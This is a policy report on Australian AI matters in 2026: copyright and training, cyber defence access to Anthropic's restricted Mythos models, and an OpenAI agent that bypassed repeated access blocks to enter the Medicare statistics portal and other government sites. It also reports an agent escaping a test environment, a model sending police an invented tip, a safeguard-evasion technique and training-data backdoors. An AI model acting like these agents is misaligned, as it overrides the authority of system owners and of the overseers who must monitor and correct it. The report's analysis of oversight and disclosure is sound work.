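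The best argument for the department's approach is political. Companies want to train in Australia, so a condition on training can benefit both sides. A charge on every American AI company looks more like a tax, and the US government has threatened tariffs over other countries' taxes on digital services. Companies could also withhold some products from a market as small as Australia's. Still, if access to Australian customers is enough to make companies report incidents, as the government's November plan assumes, it may also be enough to make them pay to use books.

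### What creators and companies want

Most creators' organisations don't oppose AI training as such. Dean Ormston, chief executive of APRA AMCOS, wants training to happen in Australia if companies license the music: "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price." The Australian Society of Authors wants licences for any use of Australian material in training. Musicians have been wary of opt-outs. One told a Senate committee in October 2025 that opt-outs would pit individual artists against "global, billion-dollar companies".

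News publishers are in a stronger bargaining position than most, since AI companies need current news and each publisher owns a lot of it. *Australia backs AI licensing under copyright rules* (Williams, 2026) reported that in March 2026 they joined music, book and screen organisations at Parliament House to argue for licensing under existing law. Rod Sims, who led the creation of the bargaining code as head of the competition regulator, rejected both of the government's options and wanted companies to negotiate or let the courts decide. He told country newspaper publishers that AI companies seemed unwilling to deal with "far fewer suppliers" than supermarkets regularly do. The comparison works for publishers but not for individual writers and illustrators, who can far outnumber a supermarket's suppliers.

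None of the proposals would solve a problem that First Nations creators face. Copyright generally needs an identifiable author and a work in some fixed form, and it usually expires 70 years after the author's death. A story that a community has passed down for centuries has no identifiable author and is far older than the copyright term, and the copyright in an old recording of it may belong to whoever made the recording. *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay*, published in the University of Melbourne's *Pursuit*, argues that the lack of copyright makes using such material "more ethically fraught, not less", because cultural protocols still apply. A community cannot protect a recording digitally if a museum has put it online. The government promised in 2023 to legislate separately for First Nations cultural knowledge, which seems a better route than extending copyright to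 cover it.

The companies mainly argue that licensing is impractical. According to *Technically impossible* (Neely, 2026), Jeffrey Bleich, Anthropic's special envoy and a former American ambassador to Australia, told the inquiry in October that licensing every piece of training content would be "technically impossible". Trellis Data, an Australian developer, argued that it was already building competitive models under existing copyright law. Neely, a technology adviser, thought both could be right, because a narrow commercial model needs much less material than a frontier one. He wanted the inquiry to ask who would bear the cost of a copyright exception, since it would transfer value from Australian creators to mostly foreign developers.

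Bleich is surely right that a company cannot find the owner of every web page. Parliament dealt with a small part of this problem in March 2026, when it passed a bill that created a scheme for orphan works, whose owners nobody can find or identify (IP Australia's *Key copyright policy priorities*). But searching for owners one by one is hopeless for billions of pages, which is a good argument for some kind of collective licence for obscure material. It is a much weaker argument for taking a bestselling novel, whose publisher is easy to contact.

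### Treaties, the Constitution and the position in December

Foreign copyright owners have a stake in the outcome because a company training AI in Australia would copy their works too. The News Media Alliance and its fellow signatories warned that Australia could become a place to "launder infringement worldwide". They argued that the proposals would breach the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, and Australia's free trade agreement with the United States. Both agreements allow exceptions only in certain special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner. An exception covering nearly everything on the open internet would be hard to fit within those limits.

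The Digital Creators Coalition argued that a fund only for Australians would breach the duty to treat American copyright owners equally. If the fund instead paid every owner in the world whose work a company had used, Australians would receive a small fraction of it. The government might avoid this problem by calling the fund a grant programme for the arts, but then it would no longer be paying people for the use of their work.

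Sims raised the possibility of a constitutional challenge, since the federal Parliament can acquire property only "on just terms". Copyright is property, but the High Court has held that a law acquires property only if it gives somebody a proprietary benefit, not if it merely takes a right away. AI companies would gain permission to copy, and it is arguable whether that is a proprietary benefit. In 1993 the court struck down a copyright fund, paid for by a levy on blank cassettes, that was meant to compensate musicians for home taping. It held that the levy was a tax that Parliament had not passed in the proper form, a mistake that careful drafting could avoid.

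Opposition grew in November, when APRA launched a campaign called "Not theirs to take" with the authors' society, The Guardian and ARIA, according to The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026). As of early December 2026, the government has not settled on a model, and training on copyright works in Australia without a licence is still as risky as it was when Rowland ruled out the exception.

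The AI standards may deal with part of the question, since the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet proposed support for creators as a condition of AI training. But paying creators to meet that condition would not make a developer's copying lawful. Unless Parliament also amends the Copyright Act, a developer could meet every standard and still be sued by any author whose work it had copied.

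## Access to the most capable models for cyber defence

Officials told the parliamentary inquiry on 18 September 2026 that training AI models in Australia would make the country safer, a benefit that would make changing copyright law easier to justify. The main witness was Abigail Bradshaw, director-general of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). Her agency already uses Mythos, a model that Anthropic has kept from the public because it is so good at finding flaws in software.

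### Why attackers and defenders want the same models

Large programs contain mistakes, some of which let an outsider read data or take control. Defenders try to find and fix these flaws before attackers can exploit them. Finding them requires reading a lot of code closely, which used to take scarce specialists weeks. AI models can now do much of that work for either side.

A software company can have a model check its code before release, and one fix then protects every customer who installs it. But an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw. Whether a new model helps attackers or defenders more therefore depends on who gets it first and how quickly fixes reach people's machines.

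The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) jointly warned on 22 June 2026 that AI lowers the barriers to attack and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use, according to Cyber Daily's *AI is ‘rapidly transforming’ cyber security risk, Five Eyes agencies warn* (2026). They advised organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be exposed, install fixes faster, deal with unsupported software, control who can log in and rehearse for a breach. None of these steps requires a frontier model, though the agencies also recommended AI tools for finding flaws and spotting unusual activity.

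ASD called AI an "unprecedented" threat in its annual threat report in October. Hackers, some working for foreign governments, were using it to find weaknesses faster and attack at greater scale, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). ASD had issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, up 80%, but the increase is a poor measure of AI's effect because ASD would also issue more warnings if it got better at detecting threats. The agency also saw huge potential benefits in AI and had used AI tools to help compile the report, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Australia Warns of 'Unprecedented' AI Threat* (2026).

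Most of the evidence that these models help defenders comes from Anthropic. The company says Mythos found more than 10,000 serious flaws between when it was first shared with selected defenders and June. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems*, the model also found flaws in classified American government systems, although it was unclear whether anyone could have exploited them immediately.

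### How ASD got Mythos

Anthropic announced the first version, Mythos Preview, in April 2026. The company gave access to the American and British governments and to about 50 mainly American companies and organisations under its Project Glasswing programme. Even the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which leads civilian cyber defence in the United States, did not have access that month, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic reportedly briefed Australian agencies without letting them use the model. ASD published advice on preparing for such models, but did not directly answer when Information Age asked whether it had sought access.

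On 3 June Anthropic opened the programme to about 150 more organisations. ASD welcomed the expansion, which it described as "including the Australian government and other Australian private companies", according to Insurance Business' *Australia gets AI tool too dangerous for public release*. Anthropic told iTnews that access was "tightly scoped" to organisations that defend critical infrastructure or that build or run systems across core sectors (*Anthropic opens Claude Mythos Preview AI program to Australia*). Anthropic would not name the Australian participants but lets them name themselves.

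Bradshaw told the inquiry that ASD had "the most advanced frontier models available", but that its access was "entirely reliant on digital connection with the United States". ASD therefore could not run the models by itself if that connection failed.

Six days after the expansion, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with strong safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government's order of 12 June barred access by all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company disabled both models for every customer. Some Australian accounts incorrectly reported that Anthropic had cut off only foreigners.

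| Date in 2026 | Who could use Anthropic's restricted cyber models |
|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview: the American and British governments and about 50 mainly American organisations |
| 3 June | Mythos Preview: opened to about 200 organisations, including ASD and some Australian companies |
| 9 June | Mythos 5: a small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Mythos 5: no customers |
| 26 June | Mythos 5: more than 100 American companies and institutions |
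| 1 July | Mythos 5: Anthropic announced that it had restored access |

The order did not cover Mythos Preview, so ASD probably kept that model throughout. If ASD was also using Mythos 5, it lost access and regained it after American partners did. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick first allowed Anthropic to supply "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that these partners were American. As late as 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the US government on when its foreign partners could regain access (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

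The US government was also approving the first users of OpenAI's newest model, and The Next Web (2026) saw a pattern in which companies release frontier models, at least at first, only to users on lists that the government manages. An Australian agency that wants the newest model may therefore need approval from the US government as well as from the company.

According to The Strategist, ASD "managed to negotiate" its access to Mythos. Negotiation may have helped, but France, Germany, Japan, India, South Korea and several other countries reportedly gained access at the same time, along with NATO and the European Union's cyber security agency. Australia's land and power are therefore unlikely to have persuaded Anthropic.

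### The case made on 18 September

The officials' evidence, which Information Age reported, comes to four claims:

- Cyber defence needs frontier models. Bradshaw called access to them "a matter of urgency" and said that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were "several leagues ahead" of their competitors.
- Australia's access now depends on a digital link to the United States.
- Models hosted in Australia would be more resilient.
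- Companies that train models in Australia would give the government early testing, information and influence. Bradshaw suggested that the government could force them to let officials test new models early and propose safety improvements.

Bradshaw said ASD was learning about AI agents' abnormal behaviour "largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations". Four days earlier she had told a summit in Canberra that Australia had an early warning system for cyber threats but no formal equivalent for AI (Xinhua's *Australia missing early warning system for AI threats* (2026)). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet wanted "access and influence" mainly for law enforcement. Helen Wilson, a deputy secretary in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, expected training to "bring some of our best and brightest home".

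Hosting a model and training one are very different, though the hearing dealt with them together. One agency might need only a few hundred chips to run a finished model, while training a new one takes tens of thousands. Hosting would mainly help ASD keep working when the link fails, while training is supposed to give the government a say in what the company does. Bradshaw's remark about urgency referred to access, which Australia can have without training a model.

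### Whether defenders need the newest models

ASD probably needs the most capable models. Foreign intelligence services look for flaws that nobody else has found, and a defender with a weaker model may miss them. But Australia gets much of the benefit without ASD. Apple, Google and Microsoft had early access to Mythos, and when they fix their products, Australian customers get the fixes too. Australia's own access matters most for software that foreign companies have no reason to check, such as a state's hospital system or a Defence network.

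The Five Eyes agencies wrote that "success will not come from having the most tools" but from getting the basics right. Gary Barlet, an executive at the security firm Illumio, told Cyber Daily it was "wishful thinking" to expect a model like Mythos to be a silver bullet. He argued that organisations could not install fixes fast enough before AI and will not manage it now, so they should plan on being breached.

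For a badly maintained network, more technicians may help more than a better model. In a hypothetical example, a hospital network has 1,000 flaws that an attacker could find with a good model. If the defenders' model finds 800 of them and staff fix 60% of those, they close 480. A better model that finds 900 would raise the total to 540, while keeping the old model and fixing 80% of what it finds would raise it to 640.

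Geomastery, an Australian newsletter, makes the argument at greater length. It describes a council water utility with three IT staff facing an attacker with a state's resources, and argues that such small operators cannot buy their way to safety. It says the federal government should therefore provide continuous patching and monitoring as a public service, and accept liability when an automatic change takes a treatment plant offline. The newsletter also doubts that ASD is the right agency to lead this, because the whole field rewards attack over maintenance and ASD "benefits" from this. That is a little harsh, since ASD publishes the country's baseline defensive advice. But ASD breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting Australian ones, and a flaw helps it break in only while the flaw remains unpatched.

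Bradshaw is therefore right about ASD and a few other expert teams. Most Australian organisations need somebody to act on what those teams find.

### What hosting a model in Australia would protect against

A model hosted in Australia would keep working if the undersea cables failed, at least until it needed maintenance from its developer. This is a good reason to host one, particularly because an enemy might cut the cables in a war, when ASD would need the model most.

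Hosting a model in Australia could also let ASD use it on secret material. An agency would be reluctant to send the code of a classified Australian system to computers in another country, even an ally's. The top-secret cloud that Amazon Web Services is building would be an obvious place to host the model.

However, a government order caused the interruption in June, while the cables were working. The letter that lifted the restrictions shows how broad they were. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick as writing that the company no longer needed a licence for "the export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models. In American export law, an export sends something out of the United States, a re-export sends it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes who uses it, or for what, within the same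 foreign country. Lutnick also lifted the rules on "deemed" exports, which cover showing controlled technology to a foreigner without moving it anywhere.

If Anthropic had been running Mythos 5 in Sydney on 12 June, it could not lawfully have kept serving Australians there. If the Australian government had ordered it to continue, the company would have had to choose which government to disobey. It would almost certainly have obeyed the US government, because its headquarters and most of its staff and computers are in the United States.

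ASD, like Defence, would be safer holding the model's weights itself. The model would then keep working whatever the US government ordered, though using it might breach ASD's licence. Australia would be reluctant to defy its closest ally in this way over a short dispute, but might do so during an attack on its power grid. Permission to hold the weights would have to be part of an agreement with the US government, because an American company could not promise it alone.

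ASD gave Australian companies similar advice in August, telling boards to consider the risk of foreign control over their AI suppliers, according to iTnews' *Foreign control of AI vendors a board-level risk, ASD says*.

### Whether stored weights would attract spies

Anyone who stole the weights of Mythos could run it without Anthropic's monitoring. Each site that holds a copy gives thieves another target, and security depends mostly on the weakest site. According to ASD, hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea already target Australia and its allies. A company training a model in Australia would also keep partly trained versions there, perhaps with some of its training software. These could be worth as much to a rival as the finished model.

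The American government would presumably also set strict terms for sending the weights abroad, since it tried to keep foreigners from using Mythos 5 at all. Sites that met those terms would cost more and might have to employ only staff whom both governments had cleared. That is affordable for the few hundred chips ASD needs, but harder at a training site with thousands of construction workers and contractors.

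Companies may also worry that the Australian government could legally force them to hand over model weights. The United States and its Five Eyes partners have laws that can compel technology providers to give intelligence agencies access, as The Strategist pointed out in its article on copyright. Australia passed such a law in 2018. A developer might want a written promise that officials would not use it to get the weights, and the government would be wise to give one, since ASD's relations with these companies depend on trust.

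None of this rules out hosting. Cloud companies already hold the weights of valuable models in several countries, and ASD is well qualified to protect a small site. But a large training site would increase ASD's workload before it improved ASD's defences.

### Whether training would bring early testing and influence

Britain is the best test of Bradshaw's last claim, because it got early access to models without hosting their training. Its AI Security Institute, a government body with its own technical staff, tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, alongside the US government and private testers. It also tested Google's Gemini 3 before release, according to a parliamentary question on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the same access to their latest models, the minister replied that the government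 does not give a running commentary on testing.

Companies gave Britain this access voluntarily. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British law. Britain got early access at least partly because it had built a team whose testing the companies found useful. Australia could build a similar team in its own AI Safety Institute, which Wilson told the inquiry has already hired Australians back from Silicon Valley. They returned even though no frontier model was being trained in Australia, which rather weakens her argument that training is needed to attract them.

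Britain's institute had helped examine Fable 5, but British customers still lost access to the model in June, along with everyone else. In July the Commons science committee concluded that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technologies, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. The committee also warned that British scientists could lose access to key technologies "at a whim" (Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026)). A £1.1 billion British plan for chips and computing would not solve the problem, because Britain could own the computers and still lack permission to run the model.

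The US government has the closest relationship with the companies. An executive order of 2 June asked developers to share their most powerful models voluntarily for cyber security testing up to 30 days before wider release, Information Age reported. When the export controls ended, Anthropic promised American officials more:

- early access to important new models and their safeguards
- staff to work beside the government's testers
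- a significant amount of computing power for testing and research
- prompt notice of serious misuse, or of ways around the safeguards
- its reports on threats before publication

Australia could ask for the same promises, which are much more specific than the "technical exchanges" in Anthropic's memorandum with the Australian government. The US government got these promises shortly after showing that it could take the company's main products off the market, and Australia has no power like that.

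Like a copyright payment tied to local training, a condition on early testing might not cover the models that a company trained in Texas, which could be its more dangerous ones. The reporting duty that Albanese announced in November would apply to frontier companies wherever they train. If Parliament passes it, ASD will get much of the information Bradshaw wanted even if no company trains in Australia. The condition would still be useful for getting early access to the models themselves. The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence backed conditions on training in November.

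### How much leverage a host country has

The Strategist's June article argued that companies were "clamouring" to build data centres in Australia because it has land, renewable energy and political stability, and is far from threats such as Iranian missiles. It argued that Australia should train models for the Americans "so that the Americans need us as much as we need them", and could also present itself to Washington as a way to relieve the overloaded American power grid.

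A developer can choose among many hosts, including American states, and will compare their conditions. If a company had 5,000 megawatts of computing around the world, a 100-megawatt site in Australia would be 2% of the total. Losing it would be annoying, but the company could move the chips. Australia would need several very large sites, or a severe shortage of power elsewhere, before it could expect a company to accept expensive terms.

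If the US government ordered another cut-off and Australia retaliated by closing an American company's data centre, Australia would be punishing a firm that had probably opposed the order. The company might lobby harder for Australia next time, but Anthropic's lobbying did not prevent the June order. A Lowy Institute article on AI and power points out that AI labs answer to the laws of their home countries, while no authority can enforce the rules between states.

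Australia might do better if potential hosts stopped competing and asked for the same terms. The Strategist named Europe, Japan, South Korea and Canada as partners, though mainly for building AI together as insurance against American restrictions. Several of their governments joined Glasswing when Australia did and also lost access to Anthropic's newest models in June. Together they could ask for notice before any cut-off and an exemption for national cyber defence agencies, which would be a small concession for the United States. The United States would also find it hard to refuse them all without explaining why it considered NATO's cyber defenders a security risk.

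### Open-weight models as a fallback

Defenders could also use open-weight models. When the US government acted in June, it was worried about a technique for getting Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic then tested other models on the same material and reported that less capable ones, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. The company had an interest in making the technique look harmless, but outsiders can check the result. It suggests that open-weight models can already handle much routine work.

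Open-weight models are a weaker substitute for Mythos 5, which Anthropic said on its return was better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. Attackers can also download open-weight models on the day of release, so defenders get no head start. The models may also contain hidden behaviour. Research by Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, cited by The Strategist, found that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can plant a hidden trigger, whatever the model's size.

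In cyber defence, the danger is mostly that a model will fail to report real flaws. An engineer who checks a reported flaw will notice if it does not exist, but if someone has trained the model to ignore a particular kind of flaw, nobody will notice until an attacker uses one. ASD could reduce this risk by running open-weight models from two or three unrelated developers and comparing what they find. It could also test them against Mythos while it still has access to both.

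That would cost far less than a training site. ASD could start now, without waiting for a new data centre, a copyright bill or an American licence. It could practise working with only those models before it has to.

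## The OpenAI agent that entered government websites in June 2026

On 15 September Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare and pays welfare benefits, confirmed a flaw in one of its websites that an OpenAI agent had used to get in. Three days later, Abigail Bradshaw described to the inquiry how ASD learned about misbehaving AI agents. The AI Safety Institute heard about the Services Australia incident on 19 September.

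An agent is an AI model that can take actions, such as opening web pages and running programs, as well as answer questions. OpenAI gave this one a research task about medical spending during internal training and evaluation, without the usual safeguards on the company's public models. On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about what followed, at Senator Fatima Payman's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts them in order.

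### Ninety-seven days

| Date in eastern Australia | What happened | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent gets into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the intrusion | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
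| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) gives the gap between the intrusion and OpenAI's email as 84 days. That count runs from 18 June, the date in California at the time of the intrusion, to 10 September, the date in Canberra at the time of the email. In a single time zone, the gap was an hour or two less than 83 days.

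OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. Up to 54 days passed before its security team recorded the intrusion, and at least 29 more before the company told anyone in Australia. The team found the intrusion only by looking back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A legal deadline that started when a company discovered an incident would have shortened the second period but not the first, when OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. Shortening the first would take better monitoring of agents while they work.

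The 29 days are hard to excuse because OpenAI had recently publicly disclosed a similar intrusion. According to the law firm Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, the company reported on 21 July that one of its agents had broken out of a test environment and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. That was three weeks before the security team recorded the Medicare intrusion.

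OpenAI's email caused further delay. It was about a "security vulnerability", and OpenAI sent it to a mailbox where members of the public report flaws in Services Australia's systems. The agency's staff handled it much as they would have handled a report from an outside researcher. They check the mailbox once a day, missed the email on the Thursday it arrived and found it on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after OpenAI had sent it. On Monday Garrett McDonald, the chief information security officer, gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" about "a potential vulnerability". His team did not confirm the flaw until Tuesday.

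A phone call to ASD, which takes reports of cyber incidents around the clock, would probably have saved most of that time. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) relayed a Guardian report that OpenAI also used AI to help write the email.

The government then took four days to get the news from Services Australia to the prime minister's office, and five more to announce it. The tabled messages show that staff worried OpenAI would make the news public before the government was ready.

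### What the agent reached

The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal agency that compiles health statistics. It then turned to the Medicare portal, where anyone can download statistics about Medicare and other health programs. The agent got around the portal's limits and into parts of the server that Services Australia had not opened to the public.

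OpenAI described the intrusion twice, first in its email and then in a public statement after Albanese's announcement. The two descriptions differ from each other about as much as each differs from the government's account.

| | OpenAI's email, 10 September | OpenAI's first public statement | Albanese, 24 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent read | Parts of internal program files and settings, and a list of files | Aggregate health statistics and internal file names | Public and non-public files |
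| What it wrote | A small test file, which it then read back | No mention | Files on an internal server |
| Personal information | No evidence of access | No evidence of access to patient records | None believed accessed "at this stage" |

On the day of the announcement, OpenAI and Prime Minister Albanese seemed to disagree about whether the agent had written anything. Novaknown noted that OpenAI's published account did not support Albanese's claim that it had, and that forensic work was continuing. But OpenAI had already conceded two weeks earlier, in an email that ABC News later obtained, that the agent had written something. The email and Albanese's claim differ only on whether it wrote one file or several.

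The government and OpenAI agreed throughout that no personal information appeared to have been exposed, and they became more confident of this over time. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quoted Albanese using the qualifier "at this stage", but by 10 November he was calling the incident "minor" for people's privacy and saying there was a "clear indication" that nobody's details had got out. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reported that he also said there had been no "broader compromises" of the government's network. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no sign of the agent taking credentials, deleting data or setting up continuing access.

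Program files and settings like these can still help a criminal plan a later attack. Services Australia began repairing and hardening the system on 14 September, before it had finished confirming the flaw.

The Medicare portal was one of four government systems that OpenAI's models entered in June, according to the Guardian report. OpenAI said its models had been looking for statistics and answers to questions about Australia. A fifth case emerged in early October. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reported that a model had gathered unpublished summaries of fire statistics from the New South Wales National Parks and Wildlife Service. OpenAI said the results it had reviewed contained no personal information. The state government believed this had also happened in June, at least 93 days before OpenAI told it on 1 October. By 10 October, Bot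 Mutiny had counted six Australian government sites.

None of these cases seems to have done much damage. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) called the Medicare intrusion the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website, which explains why it got much more attention than its immediate effects justified.

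### OpenAI's apology and evidence

Albanese spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and said afterwards that the company had taken "way too long" to tell the government and had done so in an unacceptable way. In its apology of 28 September, California time, OpenAI called the episode "a new kind of cyber incident" and said it should have handled its response better.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, repeated the apology to the parliamentary committee on 6 October. He said OpenAI's models had accessed the websites "in ways they were not directed to", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), and promised to notify others "promptly and directly" if the company's continuing review found more incidents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported that the company also admitted its first responses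 "fell short". White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reported that Kwon described new internal measures to deal with rogue agents, but the committee had only the company's word that they would work.

Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts of its models and found no unauthorised dealings with Australian government systems. He could not say whether customers had used the models that way, because the company has a zero data retention policy under which it keeps no record of what some customers do.

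Deleting all customer records helps protect them from American warrants, but it also prevents a company from later checking whether a customer's agent broke into a government website. Anthropic could reduce the problem by keeping a short log of the sites an agent visited, without the content, though even a list of sites can reveal a good deal about a customer.

Three days after Orr's evidence, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide during a test. Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable". The model used a public form, so this was not an intrusion, but it shows the same weakness in monitoring at a company that had not been involved in the Australian incidents.

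### What the rapid review found

The government published the terms of the rapid review on the day Albanese announced the incident. The *Terms of Reference* described a non-public OpenAI model "undertaking mis-aligned activity during an internet research task". A model is misaligned when it does things its developers did not intend. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led the review with ASD, the AI Safety Institute, Services Australia and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who coordinates the response to major cyber incidents. The agency that had left the flaw in its website therefore helped write the review, and the government was largely judging its own performance.

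On 10 November the government released only the 18 recommendations. It has since published the full report, in which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet criticised both sides. The department found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate but described the company's conduct since then as constructive. It expected more incidents, citing later disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic about comparable cases outside Australia.

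Critics faulted the government, although nobody in Canberra had obviously made a mistake. Staff responding to an intrusion normally want to know who did it, what they took and whether they still have access. OpenAI had admitted that the agent was its own, and the agent had taken very little and left. By those measures the incident was minor, and the technical staff were right to concentrate on repairing the website.

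The incident was unusual because a commercial AI system had broken into a government computer without anyone telling it to, and its developer had taken weeks to find out. The measures did not account for this. The officials drafting the AI standards needed to know it at once, as did the officials whom the parliamentary committee questioned on 18 September about the conditions Australia should put on AI companies. The reviewers therefore judged the existing procedures unsuited to this incident, though they thought them sound for malicious attacks.

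Their praise for the existing procedures may be too generous to Services Australia. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) had earlier examined how the agency and AUSTRAC, the financial intelligence agency, managed cyber incidents. It rated their arrangements "partly effective" and made 19 recommendations. Having staff check a public mailbox only once a day is consistent with that rating.

### What the review recommended

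Several of the review's recommendations are about getting information from AI companies. Besides the taskforce and placing officials in the companies, it recommended taking part in international initiatives and expert forums, working with the companies on technical problems, and making it easier to report near misses.

The agent's failed attempt to get data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare is an example of a near miss. No data got out, so a company has little reason to report it, but a warning might help other agencies check their own websites. The reviewers suggested protections for people who make such reports, modelled on the existing "limited use" rule. Under that rule, ASD and the National Cyber Security Coordinator can use what a company volunteers about a cyber attack to help respond to it, but regulators generally cannot use it to penalise the company. AI companies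 would probably report more with this protection. But a company could report something serious mainly to keep the information from being used against it, so the protection would have to stop well short of immunity.

On incident handling, the review mainly called for faster sharing of information between technical agencies, the agencies that support them and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, so that ministers hear early about incidents of wide public interest. It also pointed out that AI will change other kinds of emergency. Australia assigns each type of disaster to a lead department, and an agent that interfered with hospital bookings or the electricity market could cause a crisis that health or energy officials have never planned for. The reviewers wanted each lead department to reassess its plans.

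For the government's own computers, the review repeated the basic advice that Home Affairs and ASD already give, and added more use of AI in defence. It said agencies should retire old technology, take systems off the internet where they can and move data into secure central stores. One large store is a more valuable target than many small ones, but centralising still seems the better choice for a government with too few security specialists to monitor many separate stores.

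Many of the 18 recommendations only ask the government to "consider" or "explore" something. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted that the proposal on compulsory incident reporting did not set a rule or a start date.

### Was it a hack?

Albanese called the incident a hack, and many headlines followed him. OpenAI said instead that its models had accessed websites in ways they were not authorised to. The choice of word affects who gets the blame, so it helps to separate what happened on the server from what anyone intended.

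By any ordinary definition, the agent hacked the server. It got past controls, read files that were not public and left a file behind. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm and near-harm from AI, records that the agent reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks, so it did not just follow a link that somebody had forgotten to remove. Services Australia had to respond as it would to a criminal break-in, and at first it could not have known the difference.

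There is a reasonable case against the word. The site was built to give statistics to anyone who asked, the agent was looking for statistics, and most of what OpenAI reported it reading was harmless. Novaknown thought the established record "narrower than the rhetoric". But a person who climbs through a library's office window to look for a book has still broken in, so the objection is fair about the consequences and less convincing about the act.

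Under the federal Criminal Code, causing unauthorised access to restricted data is an offence only if the person intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. OpenAI may well have "caused" the access, since the Code covers anyone whose conduct substantially contributes to it. But nobody at the company is known to have wanted the agent to enter the portal, and the company apparently did not know until August that it had. Prosecutors can attribute an intention to a company if, for instance, a senior manager permitted the conduct or the company's culture encouraged it, but assigning a research task would not normally be enough. They cannot rely on any intention of the agent's either, because the Code applies to people and companies, not software.

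OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the incident, according to the Guardian. The review suggested that officials consider a new offence because of the gap between the act and the intention.

The intrusion was more than an accident, because OpenAI chose to run an agent capable of breaking into websites, without the usual safeguards and with a connection to the internet. Even if nobody intended this intrusion, a company that tests its own models for hacking ability could have foreseen the risk of one. The nearest familiar idea is negligence, which compares a developer's conduct with what a careful developer would have done. A careful developer might have let the agent read only a fixed list of sites, or a stored copy of the web, and used software to watch for attempts to get around a block.

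### Who is responsible for the flaw

Services Australia left a flaw in a public website. Information Age's *AI agents are raising the stakes for Australia's legacy IT* (2026), republished from The Conversation, argued that governments need to reduce the weaknesses that AI can find. Australian Government advice to agencies in 2026 warned of a "vulnerability storm", in which frontier AI makes known flaws and old systems more dangerous. On this view, the agent helped Services Australia. It found the flaw and took nothing of value, and its developer reported the flaw, which a foreign intelligence service would not have done.

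The argument is right about the owner's duty, but it does not excuse OpenAI. A security flaw does not entitle anyone to enter a website, and a researcher who tests a government site without permission can face prosecution even after reporting a flaw promptly. OpenAI did not report the flaw promptly. It also was not looking for flaws to fix, so it cannot claim the credit due to a researcher who was.

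The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare kept the agent out, and the agent went on to another website. If Services Australia had repaired its portal in May, the agent might have stopped, or it might have tried a third site. Website owners can protect only their own systems, but OpenAI could have prevented all of the June intrusions by restricting its agents. The duty to stop AI companies' agents from breaking into websites therefore belongs mainly with the companies.

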